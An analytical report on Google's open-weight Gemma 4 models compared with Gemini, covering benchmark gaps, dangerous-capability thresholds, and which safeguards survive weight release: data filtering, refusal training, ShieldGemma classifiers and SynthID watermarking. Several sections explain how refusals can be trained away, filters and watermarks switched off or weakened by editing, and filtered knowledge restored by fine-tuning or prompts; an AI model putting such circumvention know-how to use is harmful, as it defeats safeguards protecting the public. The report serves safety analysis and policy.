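Google's best model at the time was Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February. The table compares it with Gemma 4 31B and with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model of the same generation. The scores come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, and from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*.

| Test | What it contains | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
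|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 84.3% | 86.9% | 94.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very difficult questions from many academic subjects | 19.5% | 16.0% | 44.4% |

On GPQA Diamond, Gemma got 15.7% of the questions wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 5.7% wrong, so Gemma made almost three times as many mistakes. Their scores look close because scores bunch together near the top of a test, where there is little left to gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini gave more than twice as many right answers as Gemma.

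Tools raised both models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 7 points, so they did not close the gap. Gemma scored 26.5% with a search engine, and Gemini scored 51.4% when it could search and run code.

These comparisons are approximate. Gemini's score on Humanity's Last Exam covers questions with images as well as text, and the Gemma Team does not specify which questions it used. Google also ran Gemini at a high thinking setting, which may let it reason for longer than Gemma does in its thinking mode. Differences like these could explain a few points, but not a 25-point gap.

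The gap is smaller in the votes on Arena. Gemma 4 31B was rated 1452 at its release, according to Google DeepMind, and 1451 on 19 June 2026. The highest-rated model on the June leaderboard was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 1508. That 57-point lead means voters would prefer Claude's answer to Gemma's about 58% of the time, and Gemini's lead over Gemma was at most about as large. But the votes mostly reflect ordinary conversation, not difficult scientific or technical work.

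Gemma 4 31B roughly matched one Gemini model, Flash-Lite. It did slightly worse on GPQA Diamond and slightly better on Humanity's Last Exam, and the two were level on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images. Google runs Flash-Lite on its own servers and charges $0.25 per million input tokens, while anyone can download Gemma 4 31B for free.

### The gap by the end of 2026

The gap has grown since April, because Google has released new Gemini models but no stronger Gemma. Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October as its strongest model (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). It is hard to say how far ahead of Gemma it is, because Google DeepMind's score table for Carbon and its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, doesn't include GPQA Diamond or Humanity's Last Exam.

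The nearest thing to a shared test is GraphWalks, which has a model trace connections through a long description of a network. Gemma 4 31B scored 82.3 on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Carbon scored 96.2 on texts of 256,000 to a million tokens, so it did better on a harder version. But Gemma ran without its thinking mode, and Carbon's score covers only one kind of question.

Tests with similar names can be even more misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and Carbon scored 65.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The two versions are different tests, so the lower score doesn't show that Gemini got worse at such work in 2026. Gemma's 36% comes from a third variant, Terminal-Bench Hard.

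The gap between Gemini and Gemma is easier to follow in months than in points. It can be measured as the time since Gemini first reached the level of the best current Gemma model. That was about 12 months in April 2026 and about 20 months by early December, and it will keep growing until Google releases a better Gemma.

### Was Gemma 3 further behind?

Gemma 3 and the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro both came out in March 2025. Gemma 3 27B scored 42.4% on GPQA Diamond and Gemini scored 84.0%, a gap of almost 42 points. The gap between Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10 points.

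Much of this change comes from Gemini running out of room to improve on the test, so Gemma has gained much less ground than the points suggest. Gemma 3 made 3.6 times as many mistakes as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 made 2.8 times as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Part of the gain probably comes from the thinking mode, which Gemini 2.5 Pro already had and Gemma got only with Gemma 4.

Measured in months, the gap at release hardly changed between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The Gemma Team considered Gemma 3 27B comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had announced 13 months earlier, in February 2024. Google later improved Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the lag behind the version the team had in mind may have been shorter. Just before Gemma 4 came out, the best Gemma was about 26 months behind Gemini, and the release cut this to 12. These two releases suggest that each new Gemma roughly matches the best Gemini of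 a year before, though two releases are weak evidence of a pattern.

### Which Gemini models reached an alert threshold?

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first to reach the alert threshold for cyber attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first to reach the one for CBRN. In 2025 Google described these thresholds as "significantly below the actual CCLs", so a model can reach one without being dangerous.

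Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber threshold but not the CCL. The model solved 86 of the 102 challenges in the three older hacking sets, compared with 35 for Gemma 2. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on mitigations.

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning at once. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), it had enough knowledge to help at some stages of some CBRN attack scenarios. Google could not at first rule out that the model had reached the CCL, and released it on 1 August 2025 with extra safeguards. These included detecting serious misuse and restricting abusive accounts, neither of which would work for downloaded weights. In November, Google DeepMind wrote that further analysis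 had shown that Deep Think was below the CCL.

The table sets the general scores of these two models beside Gemma's. LiveCodeBench v6 is a set of competitive programming problems.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2025 | August 2025 | April 2026 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.0% | Not given | 84.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18.8% | 34.8% | 19.5% |
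| LiveCodeBench v6 | 74.2% (July 2025) | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Alert thresholds reached | Cyber | Cyber and CBRN | No published result |

Gemma 4 31B closely matches the model that set off the cyber alert, and it came out just over 12 months later. It is clearly weaker than Deep Think, which came out eight months before it.

The match is only approximate. Google kept updating Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by July 2025 it scored 21.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a little above Gemma. For LiveCodeBench, Google tested the Gemini models on problems published between January and May 2025, but the Gemma Team does not give the dates of the problems it used. Easier problems could explain part of Gemma's lead of almost 6 points on that benchmark.

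### What do the later Gemini results imply?

Google's tests of the Gemini 3 models are the best available evidence that Gemma 4 is not dangerous in the CBRN domain. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation, mainly in Deep Think mode. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave accurate and actionable information but left out important details at critical stages, and Google placed it below the alert threshold for CBRN. Gemma 4, released two months later, scored less than half as high on Humanity's Last Exam. Unless Gemma 4 is unusually good at weapons science for its general ability, it should also be below the threshold. This argument is stronger than any in the Gemma Team's report on Gemma 4.

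Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold in August 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that did better on some biology tests, did not reach it in November. Google had changed the threshold in between. It said version 3.0 of the framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm" and gave less weight to capability in isolation. This may well be an improvement, since a model can score well on knowledge tests without helping anyone carry out an attack. But it also makes "below the alert threshold" a weaker assurance in 2026 than it would have been under the older definition.

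The results for cyber attacks are less reassuring. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all reached the alert threshold, so Google cannot use any of them to argue that Gemma 4 is below it. But none of them reached the CCL, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is much stronger than Gemma 4 in general, so Gemma 4 is probably below the CCL too. Gemma 4 was most likely slightly above or below the alert threshold when Google published it.

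### Can general scores predict dangerous abilities?

General scores are a poor guide to any particular ability, even among closely related models. Gemma 4 31B and the related 26-billion-parameter model scored 84.3% and 82.3% on GPQA Diamond, which tests science knowledge, but 36% and 14% on Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests command-line skill. Someone relying on the science scores would have badly overestimated the smaller model's skill at the command line, which many hacking tasks require.

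The smallest Gemma 4 model is an even clearer case. On GPQA Diamond, which tests science questions, it scored 43.4%, one point more than Gemma 3 27B, which has about ten times as many parameters. But on GraphWalks, which tests keeping track of a large network, it scored 4.1 and the older model scored 32.8.

Google's own safety tests show similar differences. Deep Think mode, which lets Gemini reason for longer, did not make Gemini 3.1 Pro better at hacking. The model did considerably worse in that mode once Google accounted for the cost of the extra computing. In biology, Gemini 3 Pro improved on questions about cloning genes but showed no significant change on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

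Gemma 4 could therefore be worse at hacking than Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite having nearly the same general scores. A small model has less room to store rare facts, and the Gemma Team may have put less effort into training it to carry out long tasks. Gemma 4 could also be better at hacking, since Google had another year to improve its training methods, and the general scores can't show which is the case.

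Large benchmark gains are still a good reason to test. Google ran its full set of early warning evaluations on Deep Think because the model differed so much from earlier versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemma 4 improved on Gemma 3 by 51 points on LiveCodeBench, a larger gain than most Gemini updates make.

In May 2025, Google released a minor update to Gemini 2.5 Pro that scored one point lower than the March version on GPQA Diamond and five points higher on an earlier LiveCodeBench set. Google repeated some of its cyber tests because the March version had reached the alert threshold, and found that the update was still below the CCL. Google should run at least the same tests on a Gemma model with similar scores.

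### Does a lower score mean less help for an attacker?

An attacker who has removed Gemma 4's refusals may get more help from it than from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may contain far more knowledge about breaking into a computer network but can still refuse to provide it.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is very close to Gemma in general ability, so the difference in risk between the two comes almost entirely from who controls the weights. If both models could write the same malicious software, a criminal would have good reason to choose Gemma, because using it leaves no record at Google.

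The gap in ability limits the worst outcome. If Gemma cannot do something, removing its refusals will not help, and the attacker has to get around the safeguards of a stronger hosted model instead. The gap therefore protects against attacks that need the newest models, but not against those for which a year-old model is good enough.

### Is the gap a safety policy?

The gap looks more like a result of Google's decision to make Gemma small than like a safety policy. Google has mostly explained the small size as a way to let people run the models on their own computers. The *Gemma* home page describes "lightweight, open models", and Verdict quotes Farabet and Lacombe calling Gemma 4 "the most capable model family you can run on your hardware".

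The hardware explanation fits the numbers well. Verdict reported that Google had optimised the two larger models to run on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. In their original form, the weights take up two bytes per parameter, so the largest model that could fit would have

80 × 10⁹ ÷ 2 = 40 billion parameters,

and it would leave no memory for the conversation. Gemma 4 31B, at 64 gigabytes, is about as large as a model can sensibly be under that limit. The largest models of the two previous generations had 27 billion parameters, so Google has kept to roughly the same size for three generations.

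Google also has a commercial reason not to release the weights of its best model. It charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026). If Google published the weights under a permissive licence, any cloud company could sell access to Carbon without paying Google. But a free model about as good as Flash-Lite competes only with the cheap end of Google's business, and it may attract developers who later pay for a stronger Gemini.

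Safety may also have played a part. The Gemma Team's rule of thumb is that tests of a stronger model often give enough assurance about a weaker one, and this works only if Gemma stays behind Gemini. But the team used the gap as a reason to run fewer tests and did not promise to preserve it. The framework also sets no minimum delay between a Gemini model and a Gemma model of equal ability.

The explanations would imply different decisions if Google trained a model that fit on one chip and matched its best Gemini. If hardware were Google's only concern, it could publish the model. For commercial reasons, it might hold the model back or publish it to take customers from a rival. Only a safety policy would require Google to wait until it knew that the model's dangerous abilities were acceptable.

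Limiting a model's size limits its ability less each year. Gemma 4 31B has 15% more parameters than Gemma 3 27B but scores about twice as high on GPQA Diamond. The smallest Gemma 4 model matches Gemma 3 27B on the same test and is small enough to run on a phone. If Google relies on size to keep Gemma safe, better training methods will gradually remove that protection, even if no one decides to remove it.

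### How long does the gap protect?

A fixed gap postpones each danger by the same amount of time and prevents none of them. If Gemma matches each Gemini model 12 months later, the calculation is simple:

date a capability appears in Gemma = date it appeared in Gemini + 12 months.

On that schedule, a Gemma model would match Gemini 3.1 Pro around February 2027 and Gemini 4 Carbon around October 2027. These dates are only illustrations. Google releases a new Gemma generation about once a year, so a capability may not appear until the next release, and progress on small models could speed up or stall. A model the size of Gemma might never match Carbon at everything.

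The dates are most worrying for Gemini 4, because Google could not rule out that Argon had reached various thresholds. A Gemma model that caught up with Argon might reach them too. The gap would then have limited the risk only if the world had become better prepared in the meantime.

Google also doesn't control how long the public has to wait, because other companies publish weights too. Verdict reported that Gemma 4 31B ranked third on Arena at launch, presumably among open models, since the June leaderboard put it 43rd overall with almost the same rating. By June, 11 weeks after launch, it had fallen to eighth among open-weight entries. The leading open-weight entry was 33 points behind Claude Fable 5, a gap at which voters would prefer Claude about 55% of the time.

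If the same is true of dangerous abilities, Google's delay protects the public only until a rival publishes an equally capable model. The delay would still matter for people who want to run a model on a gaming computer, because the open-weight entries above Gemma were all far too large for that.

### Does the delay give defenders enough time?

The best argument that the gap limits risk is that even a temporary delay is valuable. Google follows this reasoning with its hosted models. Khaleej Times reported that Gemini 4 Carbon went first to selected cybersecurity defenders, through the Fairwind Program, while Google continued to test its safeguards. Carbon can find and exploit software flaws and write fixes for them. Google opened the model to developers on 10 November (*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers*, 2026), giving the defenders a 13-day head start.

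Software companies that use Carbon have a much longer head start over people who rely on Gemma. They can search their code today for the flaws that a Gemma model might be able to find in a year, and fix them before then. If enough companies did this, the next Gemma could be better at hacking than Gemma 4 and still add little risk, because there would be fewer easy targets.

The delay also lets Google learn from how people use Gemini. By the time Google released Gemma 4, it had been hosting Gemini 2.5 Pro for a year and could have checked how often people tried to use it for hacking, what they asked for and whether the answers were useful. Google has not said whether it used this kind of information when it decided to release Gemma 4.

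But a head start helps only if defenders use it. Many hospitals and small businesses run old software that nobody repairs, and a flaw that Carbon finds in such a system may still be there when Gemma can find it too. Defenders also need more time in some domains than in others. A company can repair a program in days, but a new vaccine or a better system for detecting outbreaks can take years to develop and put in place. A 12-month lag might be long enough to reduce many cyber risks, but it is probably far too short for biological ones.

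Google could make the delay more useful by tying it to evidence instead of a fixed period. For example, it could hold back a Gemma model that matched Gemini 4 Argon's hacking results until tests showed that widely used software had become harder to break into. Google might then have to delay a Gemma model with worrying biology results for much longer than a year, even if the model was small enough to run on a laptop.

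## Which technical safeguards still work after the weights are downloaded?

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is the safeguard most likely to last, because nobody can switch it off and an attacker would have to teach the model the missing knowledge. Google has not said that it filtered Gemma 4's training data for CBRN knowledge. Refusal training also comes with the weights but is much easier to undo. Google's other safety tools, such as the ShieldGemma classifiers and the SynthID Text watermark, work only if the person running the model chooses to use them. They can help an honest developer run a safer service, but they do not restrain someone who downloads Gemma to misuse it.

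### Safeguards inside the weights

A developer can build safety into the weights at two stages. Before training, it can remove documents from the data. After the main training, it can train the model on examples of good behaviour, including refusals of dangerous requests.

Refusal training may leave dangerous knowledge in the model, and researchers have not yet found a version that reliably survives further training. If the training data was filtered well, the model has no hidden dangerous knowledge to recover.

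Data filtering also protects more of what Google publishes than refusal training does. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, describes a pre-trained variant of each model and an instruction-tuned variant, which is trained further to hold a conversation. Refusal training is part of that later stage, so only data filtering protects the pre-trained variant.

### How well does data filtering work?

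O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering can keep a model ignorant even when someone tries to teach it the missing material. The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models from scratch with the same design and different data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters. They filtered out text related to biological threats in up to two steps:

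1. **A keyword list.** They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on relevant subjects. Any training document with at least two of these terms went on to the second step. About 92% of documents did not, and stayed in the data.
2. **A classifier.** A small model, trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents, judged whether each remaining document was really about the unwanted subjects or was just ordinary biology.

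The strictest filter skipped the second step and removed every document the keyword list had caught, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model. That share should be even smaller for a model the size of Gemma 4 31B, because checking a document takes the same amount of computing regardless of the size of the model being trained.

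The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself, rather than on real weapons instructions. A model that always picks the longest answer gets 46% right on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them.

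On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then trained the models for 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, and the filtered models still showed substantial resistance. This was more than ten times the amount of training that the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

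Filtering also held up when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models did not get better at the biothreat questions, but the same training quickly weakened "circuit breaking", a rival method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects after it has learned them. This matters for Gemma because many developers publish their own variants. Most presumably have no interest in weapons, but they could weaken a fragile safeguard by accident and then share the result.

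### Where does filtering fail?

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Gemma 4 can read very long documents and call outside tools such as a search engine, so users could realistically get around a filter this way.

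The problem may be less serious than it looks. The researchers point out that anyone who can find the information with a search tool could also read it without the model. But a model might still explain a difficult paper to a novice or combine information from several papers, and the multiple-choice questions do not measure how much that would help.

Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using information in the prompt, so the two methods complement each other. Even together, they failed when the researchers combined further training with information in the prompt. The researchers also added false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping the models would learn the wrong facts. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the test.

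Ten thousand training steps is not much in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands at little extra cost. They expect good data to be the main obstacle. The WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, even though they cover relatively harmless subjects. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, but only one group would have to do it.

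It is also uncertain how far the results apply to Gemma 4. The largest Gemma 4 model has about 4.5 times as many parameters as the experimental models, which were trained on 550 billion tokens, compared with 14 trillion for Gemma 3 27B. The experimental models handled only text and could not hold a conversation or reason at length. A stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary science left in its training data. The experiment covered only biology, so it does not show how well filtering would work for chemical or nuclear subjects.

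Filtering seems much less promising for cyber attacks. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works best for precise facts found in a small part of the training data. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which appears throughout the data and which Google wants Gemma to have. Google could remove guides to particular attacks, but a model that reads code well may still find flaws in it.

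Filtering training data also does little to stop a model from being rude or going along with harmful requests. In earlier experiments, researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes *easier* to trick into bad behaviour, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these behaviours require no special knowledge, so a model can learn them from almost any text.

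### What did Google filter from Gemma 4's data?

Google names several kinds of content that it filtered, but CBRN knowledge is not among them.

| Document | What Google says it filtered |
|---|---|
| *Gemma 4 Technical Report* | Certain personal information and other sensitive data, text that could lead to "unwanted or unsafe utterances", and benchmark questions |
| Model card | Child sexual abuse material, personal and sensitive data, and other content on grounds of quality and safety |
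| Training-data summary for the EU | Pornographic and violent content, and child sexual abuse material |

The last row comes from Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). Its wording is weaker than the model card's, because Google writes that its process "may" involve filtering such content.

The word "safety" could cover a CBRN filter that Google chose not to describe. Google could disclose such a filter, and how well it works, without publishing its list of dangerous terms, which a developer might reasonably keep private because it could help an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

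Gemma 4's high scores on science questions also do not show how much it knows about dangerous pathogens. In the experiment, a filter aimed at biological threats left other abilities intact, so a filtered model could still do well on GPQA Diamond.

Google has good reasons for the filters it describes. The law forbids child sexual abuse material, and a model cannot repeat a private phone number that was not in its training data. Google also says it filtered out unsafe utterances, but filtering gives weak protection against toxic behaviour. It is much more effective at keeping specialised knowledge about biological threats out of a model, and Google does not mention filtering for that.

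A CBRN filter would have to cover synthetic training data as well as web pages. Google used its Gemini 3 models to write some of Gemma 4's training data, and a capable model could put back facts that the filter had removed from the original documents. Gemma is also trained by distillation, but this need not make the filter less effective. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers distilled small models, with at most 500 million parameters, on filtered data and found that the unwanted abilities were hard to restore.

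The main drawback would be for honest users. Text about viruses is useful to people who develop vaccines, and a broad filter might make Gemma a worse starting point for a medical model. Google could reduce this problem by giving approved researchers a separate version trained on the removed text. The earliest Google could use such a filter is in the next generation of Gemma.

### How does ShieldGemma work?

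ShieldGemma is a set of separate models that check what people write to a chatbot and what it writes back. Google introduced versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters in July 2024, all based on Gemma 2. A developer who builds an app with Gemma can also run ShieldGemma and block anything it flags.

The ShieldGemma Team's *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes training the models on six kinds of harm, but reports accuracy for only the first four: sexually explicit content, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence and obscenity. "Dangerous content" includes help with firearms, explosives, terrorism and suicide. The definition does not name chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although a request for help with one would presumably count.

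To check a message, the developer's software gives ShieldGemma the message and one rule, such as a ban on hate speech, and asks whether the message breaks it. ShieldGemma must start its answer with "Yes" or "No". The software does not simply take the answer, but looks at how likely the model considered each word. In the setting that Google used for its tests, the score is

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

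If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The full formula has two extra settings that make scores more or less extreme. The team scored each message against every rule and used the highest result as its overall score.

The developer then chooses a threshold. The app would block this message at a threshold of 0.5 but allow it at 0.9. A homework app for children might use a low threshold and accept some needless blocking, while a writing tool for crime novelists would need a higher one.

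The team compared ShieldGemma with several rivals using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking messages that the classifier flags). A score of 100% would mean the classifier flagged every rule-breaking message and no others.

| Classifier | Google's test: prompts | Google's test: replies | OpenAI Moderation data | ToxicChat |
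|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82.5% | 74.3% | 81.2% | 70.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 82.8% | 75.3% | 82.1% | 69.4% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 83.0% | 75.8% | 80.5% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 71.3% | 70.5% | 68.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 77.9% | 65.6% | 72.1% | 70.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 78.2% | Not given | 79.0% | 25.4% |
| Llama Guard 1 7B | Not given | Not given | 75.8% | 61.6% |

The team's claim that all three ShieldGemma models outperformed every rival is true on average, but WildGuard did slightly better than the two smaller ones on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. The comparison also favours ShieldGemma. Google reported ShieldGemma's best possible F1 score, using the threshold that turned out to work best on each test, whereas classifiers that only answer yes or no had no threshold to adjust. Google also made its own two test sets in the same way as ShieldGemma's training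 data.

Even the best result leaves many mistakes. A classifier with 75% precision and 75% recall misses a quarter of the harmful replies, and a quarter of its warnings are false. That may be good enough to make a chatbot more pleasant to use, but not to catch help with a biological weapon, where one missed answer could matter a great deal.

The largest ShieldGemma model was barely better than the smallest, so developers can use the small one, which is faster and takes less compute. But even ShieldGemma 2B is almost as large as the smallest Gemma 4 model. Developers who choose that Gemma model because a phone has little memory may not want to add a second model to monitor it.

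### What did ShieldGemma 2 add?

ShieldGemma 2 is a 4-billion-parameter model that checks photographs and AI-generated images for sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content. *Safer and Multimodal* (Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins, 2025) announced it on 12 March 2025, the day Google released Gemma 3. Developers can also write their own rules, though Google trained the model specifically for only those three categories.

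It produces a score in the same way as the first ShieldGemma. In *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the ShieldGemma Team reported these F1 scores on about 500 AI-generated images for each rule:

| Rule | ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-4o mini | LlavaGuard 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 88.6% | 82.5% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| Dangerous | 93.7% | 84.2% | 91.0% | 85.8% |
| Violent | 85.0% | 80.1% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

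GPT-4o mini caught every violent image, but 60% of the images it flagged as violent were harmless by Google's rules. ShieldGemma 2 missed about 10% of the violent images, but only 20% of the images it flagged were harmless.

ShieldGemma 2 did less well on UnsafeBench, an outside benchmark. Its F1 score for sexually explicit images was 64.2%, still the highest of the models compared. Google had relabelled the images to match its own rules, which could have helped its model.

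ShieldGemma 2 found every dangerous image in UnsafeBench, but it also wrongly flagged 11.3% of the images that were not dangerous. This would be a problem for a service on which dangerous images are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 uploaded images are dangerous. At the same error rates, the classifier would catch all 100 and also flag

9,900 × 0.113 ≈ 1,119 harmless images,

so more than nine in ten warnings would be false. Ordinary holiday photographs are probably easier to judge than the images in a safety benchmark, so the real rate should be lower. A developer could also raise the threshold, at the risk of missing some dangerous images.

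ShieldGemma 2 classifies one image at a time. The team warns that it is not designed for conversations that mix text and images, or for harmless pictures made harmful by the words written on them. A classifier that misses such cases could still be useful as one of several checks.

Both versions are most useful when a company runs Gemma on its own servers and offers it to the public through an app. The app's users cannot turn off a filter on those servers, just as they cannot turn off Google's filters for Gemini. But a determined user can download Gemma and run it without the filter.

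### How does SynthID Text mark a text?

SynthID Text hides a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, so that someone with the right key can later tell that the model probably wrote the text. This could help a newspaper or social network recognise AI-written disinformation, for example, but it does not prevent harmful answers, such as a recipe for a toxin, or make them less useful.

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published the method in *Nature*. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each it calculates how likely every possible next token is. Without a watermark, the software picks a token at random according to these probabilities. SynthID Text changes how the software picks:

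1. **It makes a seed.** The software combines a secret key with the last four tokens of the text to produce a number. The same key and the same four tokens always give the same number, but nobody can predict it without the key.
2. **It scores the candidates.** The seed gives each possible next token a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. The software does this several times to get several independent sets of scores.
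3. **It holds a tournament.** The software draws some candidates according to the model's probabilities and pairs them up. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score wins, and a tie is broken at random. The winners meet in the next round, which uses the next set of scores, until one token is left.
4. **A detector averages the scores.** Someone with the key can recalculate the scores of all the tokens in a text. In ordinary text they average about 0.5. In watermarked text the average is higher, because high-scoring tokens won more often.

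Take a tournament with only one round and two candidates. Suppose that the model considers "big" and "large" equally likely, and that the key gives "big" a score of 1 and "large" a score of 0. The two draws are both "big" a quarter of the time, both "large" a quarter of the time, and mixed the other half. "Big" wins every mixed pair, so its chance rises from 50% to

25% + 50% = 75%.

After a different four tokens, the key might favour "large" instead. These preferences cancel out over many contexts, so the model does not overuse "big" and readers do not notice a difference.

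The detector benefits because the small preferences add up. If every token in a text were a choice between two equally likely words, the two words would have different scores half of the time, and the winner would then score 1 in 75% of cases. A quarter of the time both words would score 1, and a quarter of the time both would score 0. The average score of the watermarked text would be

(0.5 × 0.75) + (0.25 × 1) + (0.25 × 0) = 0.625.

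In an ordinary text of 20 tokens, the average typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.11 by chance, so a result of 0.625 would be weak evidence of a watermark. In a text of 200 tokens, it typically differs by only about 0.035, so 0.625 would be strong evidence. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds instead of one, which gives the detector more evidence per token.

The watermark is weak when one next token is far more likely than the others. If someone asks for the capital of France, nearly all the probability is on "Paris", so the tournament can do little to change the result. More advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token, so the watermark might be weaker in Gemma 4's text than in text from the first Gemma models, which the researchers used in many of their tests.

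### What did the experiment with Gemini show?

Google tested the watermark in its Gemini chatbot by sending equal numbers of user requests to versions with and without it, then comparing how often people clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across about 20 million answers, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate test on Gemma 7B, the watermark added only 0.57% to the time needed for each token.

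This is good evidence that a watermark can have almost no effect on quality or speed, and Google has since used SynthID Text to watermark all of the Gemini app's answers. The experiment did not test whether the watermark helps catch misuse. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that editing a text weakens the watermark, especially when another model rewrites it.

### Why does downloaded Gemma leave no watermark?

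SynthID Text watermarks Gemma's output by changing how the software running the model picks each token, not by changing the weights. People who download Gemma run that software themselves, so their output is watermarked only if they turn the watermark on, and someone writing fake product reviews has no reason to do that.

Google DeepMind knew about these limits. In May 2024, it wrote that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet" and announced that it would give developers the text watermark to build into their own models (Google DeepMind, 2024). It did so that October (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024). In the *Nature* paper, Dathathri and colleagues call open models a challenge because watermarking is hard to enforce when many people run the models independently.

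Even when a developer turns the watermark on, the detector needs the same key that the developer used, so Google could not recognise the text unless the developer shared that key. If thousands of developers each had their own key, a newspaper checking a suspicious article would have to try them all, and it still could not identify text from a copy of the model running without the watermark.

In principle, a developer could train a model to produce watermarked text by itself, which would build the watermark into the weights. SynthID Text does not do this. As with refusal training, anyone who has the weights might be able to weaken such a watermark by training the model further.

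### Who do the other tools help?

ShieldGemma and SynthID Text are part of Google's Responsible Generative AI Toolkit, a collection of guides and software for people who build products with language models. Google's *ShieldGemma* guide lists two other tools. LLM Comparator helps developers compare the answers of different models, and Agile Classifiers is a method for building a filter for a particular rule from a few examples. A bank could use Agile Classifiers to stop its chatbot from giving investment advice, which ShieldGemma was not trained to detect.

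In its report on Gemma 4, the Gemma Team presents the toolkit partly as a defence against "malicious applications". This is optimistic, because a malicious developer can ignore guidelines for responsible use. The guidelines can still prevent careless mistakes by people who want to follow them.

Gemma Scope is for researchers who want to understand what happens inside a model. *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for Gemma 2, together with the first ShieldGemma. A language model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers in which many ideas overlap. Gemma Scope uses small neural networks called sparse autoencoders to separate this activity into a much larger number of features, each of which may match something a person can recognise. Researchers can then see which features are active when the model answers a question.

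It is useful for research that may lead to better safeguards, but it is not a safeguard in the same sense as ShieldGemma because it does not block anything. For example, tools of this kind could help answer O'Brien and colleagues' question about how a model that never learned a subject differs internally from one that only learned to hide its knowledge.

### Do people use the tools with Gemma 4?

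In its launch posts and technical papers on these tools, Google does not say how many developers use them. Its download count for Gemma does not list ShieldGemma separately. Even a separate count would be only a rough guide, because a developer can download a classifier, try it once and leave it out of the finished product. The one well-documented case of large-scale use is SynthID Text in Gemini, where Google made the decision to use it for everybody.

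Google also seems to have updated its classifiers less often than it has updated Gemma itself. In August 2026, four months after the first Gemma 4 models came out, Google's *ShieldGemma* overview page still listed only the text classifiers based on Gemma 2 and the 4-billion-parameter image classifier from 2025.

An older classifier can still check a newer model, since it needs only the text or image and not the model's weights. But Gemma 4 can do several things that ShieldGemma was not made for:

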